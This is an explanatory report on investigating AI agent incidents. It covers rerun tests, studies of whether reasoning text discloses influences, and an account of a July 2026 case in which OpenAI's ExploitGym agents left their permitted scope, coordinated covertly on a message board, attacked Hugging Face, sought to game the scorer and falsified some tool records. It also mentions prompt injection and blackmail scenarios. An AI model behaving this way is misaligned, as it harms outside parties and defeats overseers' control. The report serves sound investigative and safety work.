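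Yagubyan also found that 60% of splits began in the first two steps, but most of the tasks needed only two or three tool calls, which left little room for splits to begin later. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on 100 tasks. The share of tasks that split by the second step ranged from about 5% for Claude and GPT-5 to half for Llama. Tasks with longer paths also produced a greater number of different action sequences, so the 40-step refund run would probably vary more than Yagubyan's short tasks.

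### Rerunning the refund agent without the forum page

An investigator doesn't need the agent to repeat all 40 steps. The useful question is how often the agent requests customer details when the forum page is in its context, compared with how often it does so otherwise. Researchers call this a counterfactual test, because it examines what would have happened under a condition that did not hold. It could go like this:

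1. Restore the context and the test systems as they were just after step 9, when the agent had opened the forum page.
2. In half of the reruns, leave the page as it was. In the others, replace it with a page that contains no code for fetching whole records.
3. Let the agent continue until it writes the script.
4. Check by a fixed rule whether the script requests the field that later leaked.
5. Compare the two rates.

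A handful of reruns is not enough. Suppose the true rates are 30% with the page (p₁) and 10% without it (p₂), with an average p̄ of 20%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting one that does. The number of runs needed in each condition is then

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

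= [1.96 √0.32 + 0.84 √0.30]² / 0.04 ≈ 62.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two standards. The investigator needs 124 reruns. If each rerun takes 17 steps to get from the forum page to the script, that is about 2,100 model calls, which is practical for a serious incident. Distinguishing 30% from 20% would take nearly 300 runs per condition.

Rare behaviour is much harder to test. If the agent requests the leaked field in only 1% of reruns, the investigator needs 299 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Canale and Soulis had this problem when they looked for a fairly strong agent's mistakes to study by re-execution. In 210 attempts at 70 tasks, only three of its failures recurred reliably when it tried the task again from the beginning. When they restarted those three runs from an early step, the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations. Investigators are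 more likely to have to explain a one-off failure when the agent is stronger.

### What the comparison establishes

If the rates are 30% with the page and 10% without it, the page makes this model more likely to request the field in this situation. That finding describes the model's tendency, and is a good reason to change how the company's agents treat code from forums.

It is weaker evidence about what caused the leak in run 118. If the same 100 runs were done with and without the page, 30 would leak with it and 10 without it. At most 10 of those 30 leaks would have happened anyway, so at least 20 needed the page. Ignoring the uncertainty in the measured rates, a leak that occurred with the page in the context therefore has at least a two-thirds chance of having needed it. The page is a likely cause of the leak in run 118, but the investigator has only one transcript and can't tell whether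 that leak would have happened without it.

Settling this would require rerunning the agent with the same random choices but a different page. Shah notes that this is hard because the two runs soon produce different text, and a random choice that picked a word in the original has no clear counterpart in a different sentence.

The result can also be misleading if the forum page and the package's manual give the same advice. The rates might then look like this:

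| In the agent's context | Scripts that request the field |
|---|---|
| Page and manual | 30% |
| Page only | 30% |
| Manual only | 30% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing either source alone changes nothing. Shah handles such combinations with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among participants. It adds the sources in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Here the page adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and none if second, so its share is 10 points, as is the manual's. The number of combinations doubles with each additional source, which limits the method to a few suspected sources.

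The choice of replacement page also affects the result. A blank page might send the agent looking for another source, so a harmless page on the same subject is a better comparison. The comparison must also cover the script, not just the agent's next action. *AgentDiff*, a 2026 study unrelated to the similarly named attribution tool, examined 1,800 runs of a small model. When the researchers reworded parts of an input that carried its meaning, the agent's first action usually stayed the same, but its later reasoning increasingly diverged from the original.

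### Tests of this kind on agents

Shah's method looks for the step, rather than the input, that decided the outcome. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. The refund causes the harm, but the agent decided to issue it one step earlier. To find that step, Shah has the model choose again at each step in turn, continues the run from there many times, and measures how often it still ends badly.

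When the agent chooses again at an early step, it also chooses again at every later step, so the early step can seem to matter when it didn't. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still changes the result. In the refund run, if a new choice at step 26 often prevents the leak and a new choice at step 33 never does, the agent had already committed itself to the leak when it wrote the script.

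The evidence for the method comes from artificial models with a known cause built in. In one, the result was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The calculation gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant step almost nothing, which is close to correct. This shows that the mathematics works, but not how well the method would do on a real agent with a messy history.

Canale and Soulis work with real models, though still in a simulated office. They take runs in which an agent failed, restore the exact state before one step, replace that step's action and let the same agent continue five times. They also do this with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The placebo was essential because when they restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded anyway. If an investigator changes one thing, reruns the agent once and sees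 the problem disappear, that is therefore only weak evidence that the change fixed it.

Their test also distinguishes a repair from a cause. Having the agent open a document it had skipped can fix a run even if the run went wrong earlier or for another reason. Canale and Soulis say an effective correction can coincide with the earliest cause but need not.

Other methods avoid some of the expense or apply the test elsewhere:

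- *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and reruns what follows if a program such as a Python interpreter can do so. Otherwise it predicts the result, which makes the evidence weaker, much like graph edges that a model infers without a rerun.
- *ExpGuard* (2026) reruns agents from the same saved point with an original and a neutralized piece of stored experience. It uses the results to train a warning system that needs no reruns during normal work.
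- AttriGuard, according to *ExpGuard*, tests while the agent is working whether a proposed tool call depends on untrusted text.
- For groups of agents, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, which holds the history fixed and tries alternative messages from one agent.

A check during the run has an advantage for investigators because the exact context, model and outside systems are still available. But the company would have to save the result with the transcript and guess in advance which actions might matter later.

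### Do models mention what influenced them?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If the refund agent had written "the forum example fetches the full record, so I will do the same", most readers would accept that as the explanation. Researchers have tested how reliable such text is by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

Early results suggested that recorded reasoning often omits what influenced a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hints on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of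 the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated this design with 12 models that their developers have released for anyone to run. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. These results are more mixed than the first ones, so a reader of recorded reasoning needs to know which model wrote it.

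How often models acknowledge an influence also depends on its kind. Models acknowledged 35.5% of the hints in Young's "consistency" category and 53.9% of those that appealed to the user's own opinion. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, they would leave out influences like the forum page, since the agent presumably saw the code sample as helpful.

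These rates give a rough idea of how much an investigator can infer when the model doesn't mention the page. Suppose the investigator starts with a 50% belief that the page influenced the script, and assume that the model never mentions an influence that wasn't there. Finding no mention lowers that belief to about 9% if the model acknowledges influences 89.9% of the time, but only to about 38% if it acknowledges them 39.7% of the time.

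The rates may not carry over to agents. In the experiments, the hint came with the question, whereas the forum page entered the refund agent's context 17 steps before the script. The experiments also left out the newest closed models, which many agents use. The measurement is uncertain too. In earlier work, Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

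### The case for using reasoning text anyway

An explanation can be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint experiments set the wrong standard, because a model's text can reflect how it reached an answer without mentioning the hint that prompted it. The refund agent might write that it needs the whole record to find the order number. That could be a real step in its decision, even if the forum page had suggested it. The paper also warns that a model may mention a hint that had no effect, so finding a mention can mislead too. Its experiments used small models, with at most eight billion parameters, so they support the criticism of hint tests more than they support claims that today's agents are reliable.

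Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that reasoning text can be informative for monitoring without mirroring the model's internal calculation. For an investigator, this is the stronger argument. Reasoning text helped Anthropic describe what its models had believed about their surroundings in the incidents it found in July. It can also narrow the search. An investigator with 25 earlier steps to choose from can use a sentence about the forum page to decide which input to test first.

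A motive mentioned in an agent's reasoning still doesn't prove why it acted. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) examined scenarios in which a model, acting as an agent, resorts to blackmail. The model's reasoning sometimes includes sentences about self-preservation that look like a motive. To test them, the study had the model rewrite its reasoning many times from a given sentence onwards, and compared the outcomes when the idea was absent. One attempt is often not enough to remove an idea, because the model may express it again a few lines later. The sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although someone who read a single transcript would probably have reported them as the reason.

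The same method could test a sentence in the refund transcript. If the agent wrote that it was following the forum example, the investigator could have the model continue several times from just before that sentence and check whether the scripts request fewer fields when the reasoning leaves out that idea. This requires the exact model and the full reasoning text.

### When the provider withholds the reasoning

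The investigator often doesn't have that text. Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and others return none. The missing part can be most of what the model wrote. In Canale and Soulis's tests, GPT-6 Astra produced an average of 4,275 tokens per answer, of which 4,163 were hidden reasoning, so a transcript of the visible part would contain less than 3% of the text.

An investigator who has only the final answers would also miss most acknowledgments of the hint. In a simple keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. A summary might fall in between, but if it doesn't mention the forum page, its reader can't tell whether the model never considered the page or the summary left it out.

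A provider that keeps the full reasoning could release it to the customer or an outside investigator after an incident, but only if the request arrives before the provider deletes it. In the refund case, the provider would already have deleted the reasoning by the time the request arrived.

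## What did investigators recover after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

Investigators recovered a detailed timeline of the intrusion and traced most of the agents' messages to the runs that wrote them. They are less certain why the agents attacked, and some of the records are gone.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software, in sandboxes without direct internet access. Agents in the test built an unplanned route into Hugging Face's servers, going through an internal service for installing software packages and then through several outside services.

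Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems, and OpenAI investigated its own test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a third investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

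| Investigators | Main records | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions, largely from logs on a sandbox the agents had used | Who ran the agents, and what the agents were reasoning |
| OpenAI | Alerts, service logs, transcripts, files from an outside account | Until July 20, any link to Hugging Face |
| METR and Redwood | About 1.2 million message entries and 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI | Activity outside those two datasets |

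### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. By then, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. The company could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, probably built on a harness for security research, but not which model was behind it. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions. The models were actually being tested by their own developer, with their safeguards deliberately reduced for the test.

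A wrong guess about the operator could have had serious consequences. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Hugging Face could not name a confirmed operator for four days after the announcement.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) gives a final count of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. These are the actions the company was "able to recover", according to its technical report, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face rebuilt them from the agents' logs on a code sandbox hosted by the cloud company Modal and rented by one of Modal's customers. Much of the evidence therefore came from a machine that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. If those logs had disappeared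 with the sandbox, Hugging Face would have had to rely mainly on its own server logs.

The sandbox logs also cover the preparation. A chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the recovered actions for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 | 1,130 |

According to OpenAI, agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on July 11 (all times here are UTC). At least 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, came before that, and Hugging Face's own servers would have had little record of them.

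The earliest action investigators recovered is from 02:28 on July 9, six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed case of an agent running code in that sandbox. The times may differ because the log includes earlier failed attempts, or because the companies counted different things as actions.

Fortune, citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most of the 17,600 actions led nowhere. An investigator has to separate the few that mattered from thousands of dead ends, which is the dependency problem again on a larger scale. The sandbox logs also did not reliably show how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's technical report describes "an autonomous AI agent", while Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and transcripts, counted about 700 that took part in the attack.

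### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI had come across parts of the same behaviour several times before anyone connected it to Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | Training and evaluations continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to send messages; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
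| July 5 | The package service had failed, and an alert followed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access; OpenAI saved the service's storage and rebuilt it |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared evidence |

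The responders in June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and of how significant the communication was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day. The relevant information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests, even though no log was missing and responders had already found it.

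On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert two days later didn't point to Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the connection emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found and learned that they had already been revoked.

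Three matches of differing strength linked the investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. This was consistent with a single incident, but two different attackers can hold copies of the same stolen credential. Hugging Face had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package service in its evidence, which pointed to a particular machine at OpenAI. Hugging Face may not have recognized the hostname's significance until OpenAI called, since an outsider has no reason to know the name of another company's internal server. Finally, both companies had found the same account at an outside storage provider, where the agents had kept files. Any other explanation would have to account for all three matches.

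### One credential for many runs

It was harder to establish which of OpenAI's runs had done what. Until early July, many of the research workloads shared a credential for the package service, so a log entry under that credential didn't show which workload it came from. The borrowed employee account in the refund example posed the same problem, but with far fewer possible users.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after agents had used it to gain administrator access. This closed that route, but messages still couldn't be reliably attributed, because agents on the new board chose their own names and anyone could post under any name. On July 13 an agent mistakenly posted as another one and set off an action nobody wanted.

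Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but an investigator still needed a transcript to link the key to a run.

At first, Wijk and colleagues were unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. They became more confident only after they had enough transcripts to find the tool calls that wrote the messages. In effect, they used the harness's records to supply the identities missing from the service's log.

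Hugging Face had a similar problem. The agents used login tokens that real users had accidentally exposed on the internet, so some of Hugging Face's log entries would have named those users.

### Three visits to OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their evidence grew each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message entries |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later about 1.2 million |
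| August 5 and 6 | About 285 | About 1.2 million |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million |

OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the researchers tested how complete this selection was using a random sample of messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of them to a source among the transcripts. OpenAI later traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

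For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, collecting every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's location and the start of a message name. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. The search found far more than the first method and required knowing only a place that nearly all the agents had used, rather than what the important steps would look like.

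The copy of the board's storage held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names with the prefix that agents used for messages, and 87% of these were pieces of files that agents had split up to send. When the pieces are put back together, the 1.2 million entries come to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The researchers could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified, but they ran or inspected far fewer.

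They did not work directly with the other 18.8 million entries. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine a sample, which seemed to contain no deliberate messages. Most of the sample came from agents trying to cheat on security tasks, and less than 5% looked like ordinary use of the package service.

The transcripts contained the models' full reasoning text, and many were millions of tokens long, so the researchers used AI tools for most of the reading. These tools made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

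The arrangement also affects how independent the findings are. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some editing decisions.

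### How complete were the transcripts?

To estimate how much the final set of transcripts covered, the researchers drew 100 random messages from July 7 to 13, leaving out file pieces. An AI tool then searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message.

- For 93 messages, it found the exact action.
- For another six, it found the agent, or an agent whose script had sent the message, but not the action.
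- For one, it found neither.

In some of the six cases, the message was posted between half an hour and three and a half hours after the transcript ended. In others, the agent's sandbox had been reset, which removed the recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. The messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending.

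From this sample, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 95% to almost 100% for the share of messages with a known agent, and about 86% to 97% for the share with a known action. A separate estimate of the activity lost to the resets, based on how long they lasted, is 3% to 4%, which is consistent with the sample.

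These percentages describe one message board. Agents also communicated in other parts of the package service and through outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the package service, so even if none of the rest could be traced, about 88% (0.95 × 0.93) of the service's messages would have a known action. There is no comparable figure for the outside websites. The researchers' scans suggest that agents sent only a small share of their messages there, but most of the scanned transcripts were in the dataset because they mentioned the main board, so agents that used only other channels could easily be missing from it.

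### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these in the time available. The researchers built their own. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in the reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time t₁ at one step and t₂ exactly n steps later, the estimate for a step k steps after the first is

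t = t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁).

For example, if an agent saw the time 14:00 and then, 40 steps later, 14:20, the method would estimate that the tenth step after the 14:00 reading happened at 14:05. The method treats all steps as equally long, so a single slow command can shift the estimates around it.

To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. This test was easier than the real task because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had a close neighbour.

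OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions. The researchers' times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time. The other ten actions fell between those, and the researchers' estimates for them were right to within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to date the stages of the attack, but not to tell which of two agents acted first when their actions were a minute apart.

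The result can also be compared with OpenAI's technical report, which the researchers did not see before it was published.

| Event | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the new board | July 8, 16:01 | July 8, about 23:00 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41 | July 10, about 09:40 |
| First data from a Hugging Face production server | July 11, 04:38 | July 11, about 04:40 |
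| First command run on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | July 11, about 16:00 |

Three of the four agree closely. The comparison is not fully independent because the researchers took some technical details from timelines the two companies had already published.

The seven-hour difference in the first row probably comes from how each side defined a message. According to the researchers, the agent that founded the board found it could create folders in the package service and made several as a test. Seven hours later, it named a folder with a request for help. OpenAI's time fits the first test folder. Both actions would look much the same in the service's log, and only the agent's reasoning shows which was meant for other agents to read.

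The reports also differ on how many credentials were found on July 10. OpenAI counts 14 and the researchers count two, although the times they give are a minute apart.

### Why the agents attacked, and on whose authority

OpenAI and the outside researchers had the same kind of evidence about the agents' motives but emphasized different motives. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to test tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get a passing score on tasks they believed were impossible.

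The researchers based their view partly on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI tool classified about 60% of them as mainly interested in the scorer, and roughly 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Written reasoning can also omit what influenced a model.

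One of OpenAI's figures supports the idea that agents turned to the board because they were stuck, and it doesn't depend on the reasoning text. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This isn't conclusive, because stuck agents also tend to work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board anyway.

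OpenAI staff had approved the test, but its instructions allowed agents to use only one specified weakness in an assigned target. Many agents recognized in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Agents also assigned work to one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent in the same test, which no one at OpenAI had asked to coordinate anything.

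### What stayed uncertain

- The researchers had a single transcript from before July 6, when the rebuild of the package service wiped the earlier message board. OpenAI had saved the old service's storage, and its report dates messages from May and June, so it still has some evidence from that period.
- OpenAI copied the new board's storage on July 20. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service on July 13 and again on July 19, so they could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. The researchers saw failed attempts to do this but no successful ones. They had no transcripts from July 19.
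- Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all 11 of the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but don't know what it was and did not examine the ends of those transcripts. OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for it. Hugging Face's count for July 12 is about half that of the day before, which fits a mass stop without explaining it.
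- About 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call records that agents had falsified, in small tests as far as the researchers could see, although OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.
- Nobody could question the main model. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The researchers therefore couldn't rerun an agent from a saved point to test what had influenced it.
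- OpenAI set the scope. It covered June 26 to July 13 and seven questions, and left out how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether there had been similar incidents.

In new tests, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the harness and instructions used in its public products. Like other reruns, these tests show how models tend to behave, but not why a particular agent attacked Hugging Face in July.

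### What was visible in public

The agents left a lot of material in public places. They exchanged commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face and kept files in the outside storage account. On July 11, an agent in a separate test run read four files of results from the attack without entering the servers they came from. Anyone who had found the dataset at the time could presumably have read those files too, though the agents encrypted some other material.

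Investigators at both companies used such traces. OpenAI followed a publicly stored file to the outside storage account, where it found the credentials that connected the two incidents. Hugging Face had found the same account separately, before it knew whose agents had used it.

People outside both companies could work out less. OpenAI did not at first name the package service that its agents had exploited. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that it had been confirmed as JFrog's Artifactory and cites public release notes that credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities in it. These details do not show what the agents did with Artifactory.

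Outsiders also can't repeat the comparison that identified OpenAI, because Hugging Face removed live credentials and hostnames from its public replay of the attack and OpenAI calls the storage provider only "Organization 1", both for good security reasons. The public has to take the match on trust, but Hugging Face and OpenAI both confirm it.

### "No evidence of" and "did not happen"

On July 17, OpenAI knew of no evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The evidence was in its own transcripts and on its package service, but nobody had searched them for it. To judge a "no evidence" statement, a reader needs to know what records the event would have left, whether they survived, and whether anyone checked them.

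By this standard, similar statements about the intrusion deserve different amounts of trust.

| Statement | What investigators searched | How much it supports "did not happen" |
|---|---|---|
| No agent tried to alert a human (Wijk and colleagues) | All of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning | Strong for the agents in the dataset; the search found three to six that considered it |
| No agent succeeded in deleting messages (Wijk and colleagues) | Transcripts up to July 13 | Weak for the following week, when agents regained administrator access |
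| No evidence of harm at the storage provider beyond the one account (OpenAI) | OpenAI's investigation | Hard to judge without the provider's own logs |
| No evidence of tampering with public models and datasets (Hugging Face) | What it had examined by July 16 | Moderate; the company was still assessing the damage |

Hugging Face used stronger words for its published software, which it said it had "verified clean". This suggests somebody compared the software with what it should contain. Such a check can detect a change even if the attacker's actions are missing from every log.

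The later account of the damage is more definite than the one from July 16. According to Schneier, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. To rule out any other access, Hugging Face needs a complete record of what the agents read on its servers. The 17,613 recovered actions can't provide that on their own, because the agents may have taken other actions that the company couldn't recover.

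## How reliable are AI tools at analyzing agent records?

AI tools can search far more agent records than people can read, but investigators still have to check what the tools report. In 2026, researchers tested six leading models on long agent runs, and the best model found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion used such tools anyway, because reading everything themselves would have taken years.

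### Why investigators use models

One person could read the whole refund transcript. If each of its 40 steps adds 10 kilobytes of text, it has about 65,000 words and takes four or five hours to read. Other transcripts are much longer. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 records of agents that answered research questions or repaired software. The software records averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and the longest of the 148 records had 7.5 million.

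A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if the 1,300 or so transcripts in the Hugging Face case had only a million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them.

Judging a run takes longer than reading it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures in runs of at most 130 steps. When an agent had failed to find something online, the experts had to visit the same websites to check whether the information was there. They were still unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them with each other.

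A keyword search is faster, but it finds only what someone thought to search for. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, checked 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, including runs that had passed their tests. In one of these, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment. A simple pattern search missed 77% of the unsafe actions they identified.

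### The usual procedure

Investigators usually split the records into pieces that fit in a model's context and have the model label each piece. The model then summarizes what it found, and someone reads the important passages in the raw record.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. They searched the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. For each piece of the transcripts, the model listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up the surrounding text and wrote reports. The researchers then read reports and some of the passages they were based on.

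Each stage can introduce errors. Splitting a transcript can separate a decision from the page that prompted it, and a mislabeled passage may never reach a human reader. The last stage is also a bottleneck because the models wrote well over a thousand pages, and for several of the 12 searches the researchers had no time to read much of the analysis.

### Benchmarks for finding the agent and the step

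Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, a benchmark that gives a model the log of a failed run by a team of agents. The model has to name the agent responsible and the step with the decisive error, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Experts determined the correct answers by reading the logs, not by rerunning the agents.

The 184 failures come from 127 systems. Software assembled 126 of them, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents with longer logs. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with GPT-4o: showing the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking which half of the log contained the mistake.

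Showing the model the whole log worked best for naming the agent, and was right 53.5% of the time on average. Going through the log step by step worked best for naming the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would score about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the models did only slightly better than chance at naming the step. On Magentic-One logs of more than 90 steps, their accuracy on the step fell close to zero.

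Naming the agent is easier than finding the decisive step, partly because there are fewer candidates. Magentic-One has five agents, while its logs have up to 130 steps. An agent also acts many times in a run, so a model that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent. A general impression of how each agent behaved may be enough to identify the weak one, but the decisive step can be a single detail in a long log. The refund run had only one agent, so its investigator would only have to find the step, which is the harder task.

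TRAIL tests whether a model can identify the location and type of every error in an agent's record. Its 148 records contain 841 errors that people marked by hand. On the strictest measure, which requires both location and type to be right, the best model in 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 18.3% on research questions and 5.0% on software repair. For location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. Three of the eight models couldn't process the full software records.

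Nearly every model in that test failed to identify errors in which an agent had lost track of its context or instructions. The refund agent would have made this kind of error if it had lost track of an instruction to leave out customer names.

### Results in 2026

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists the best published scores on Who&When. Traverse, a newer benchmark from Rahman and colleagues, has runs that are typically much longer than those of the automatically assembled teams. People marked the first mistake in each failed run.

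| Runs | What the tool must find | Best score in Zhang and colleagues' tests (2025) | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Decisive step | 25.5% | 52% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Decisive step | 13.8% | 28% |
| Traverse, software repair | First mistake | No test yet | 26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | First mistake | No test yet | 32.3% |

The Who&When scores have improved a lot. For the 25.5% in the first row, the model was also given the correct answer to the agents' task. Without it, the best score was 16.6%. The 13.8% in the second row came from OpenAI's o1, not GPT-4o. The Traverse scores are for general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Models released since then may do better.

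Special training also helps. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes. It located first mistakes better than the much larger general models, including on scientific tasks not included in its training. But a company investigating its first incident is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled runs of its own agent to train on.

A tool that only finds roughly where an error occurred can still save work. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical error in a long run, gets within five steps of it 72.8% of the time. In the 40-step refund run, checking five steps either side of the method's answer would mean reading up to 11 steps. If the method worked equally well there, an investigator could read about a quarter of the transcript and find the error about three times in four.

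### What the scores do and don't measure

A tool can score well at finding the step that caused a failure without reading the record, if that step is usually in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up, so the step labelled as the cause was usually the last one. A rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. GPT-4o scored lower than the rule on all three because it tended to pick an earlier step.

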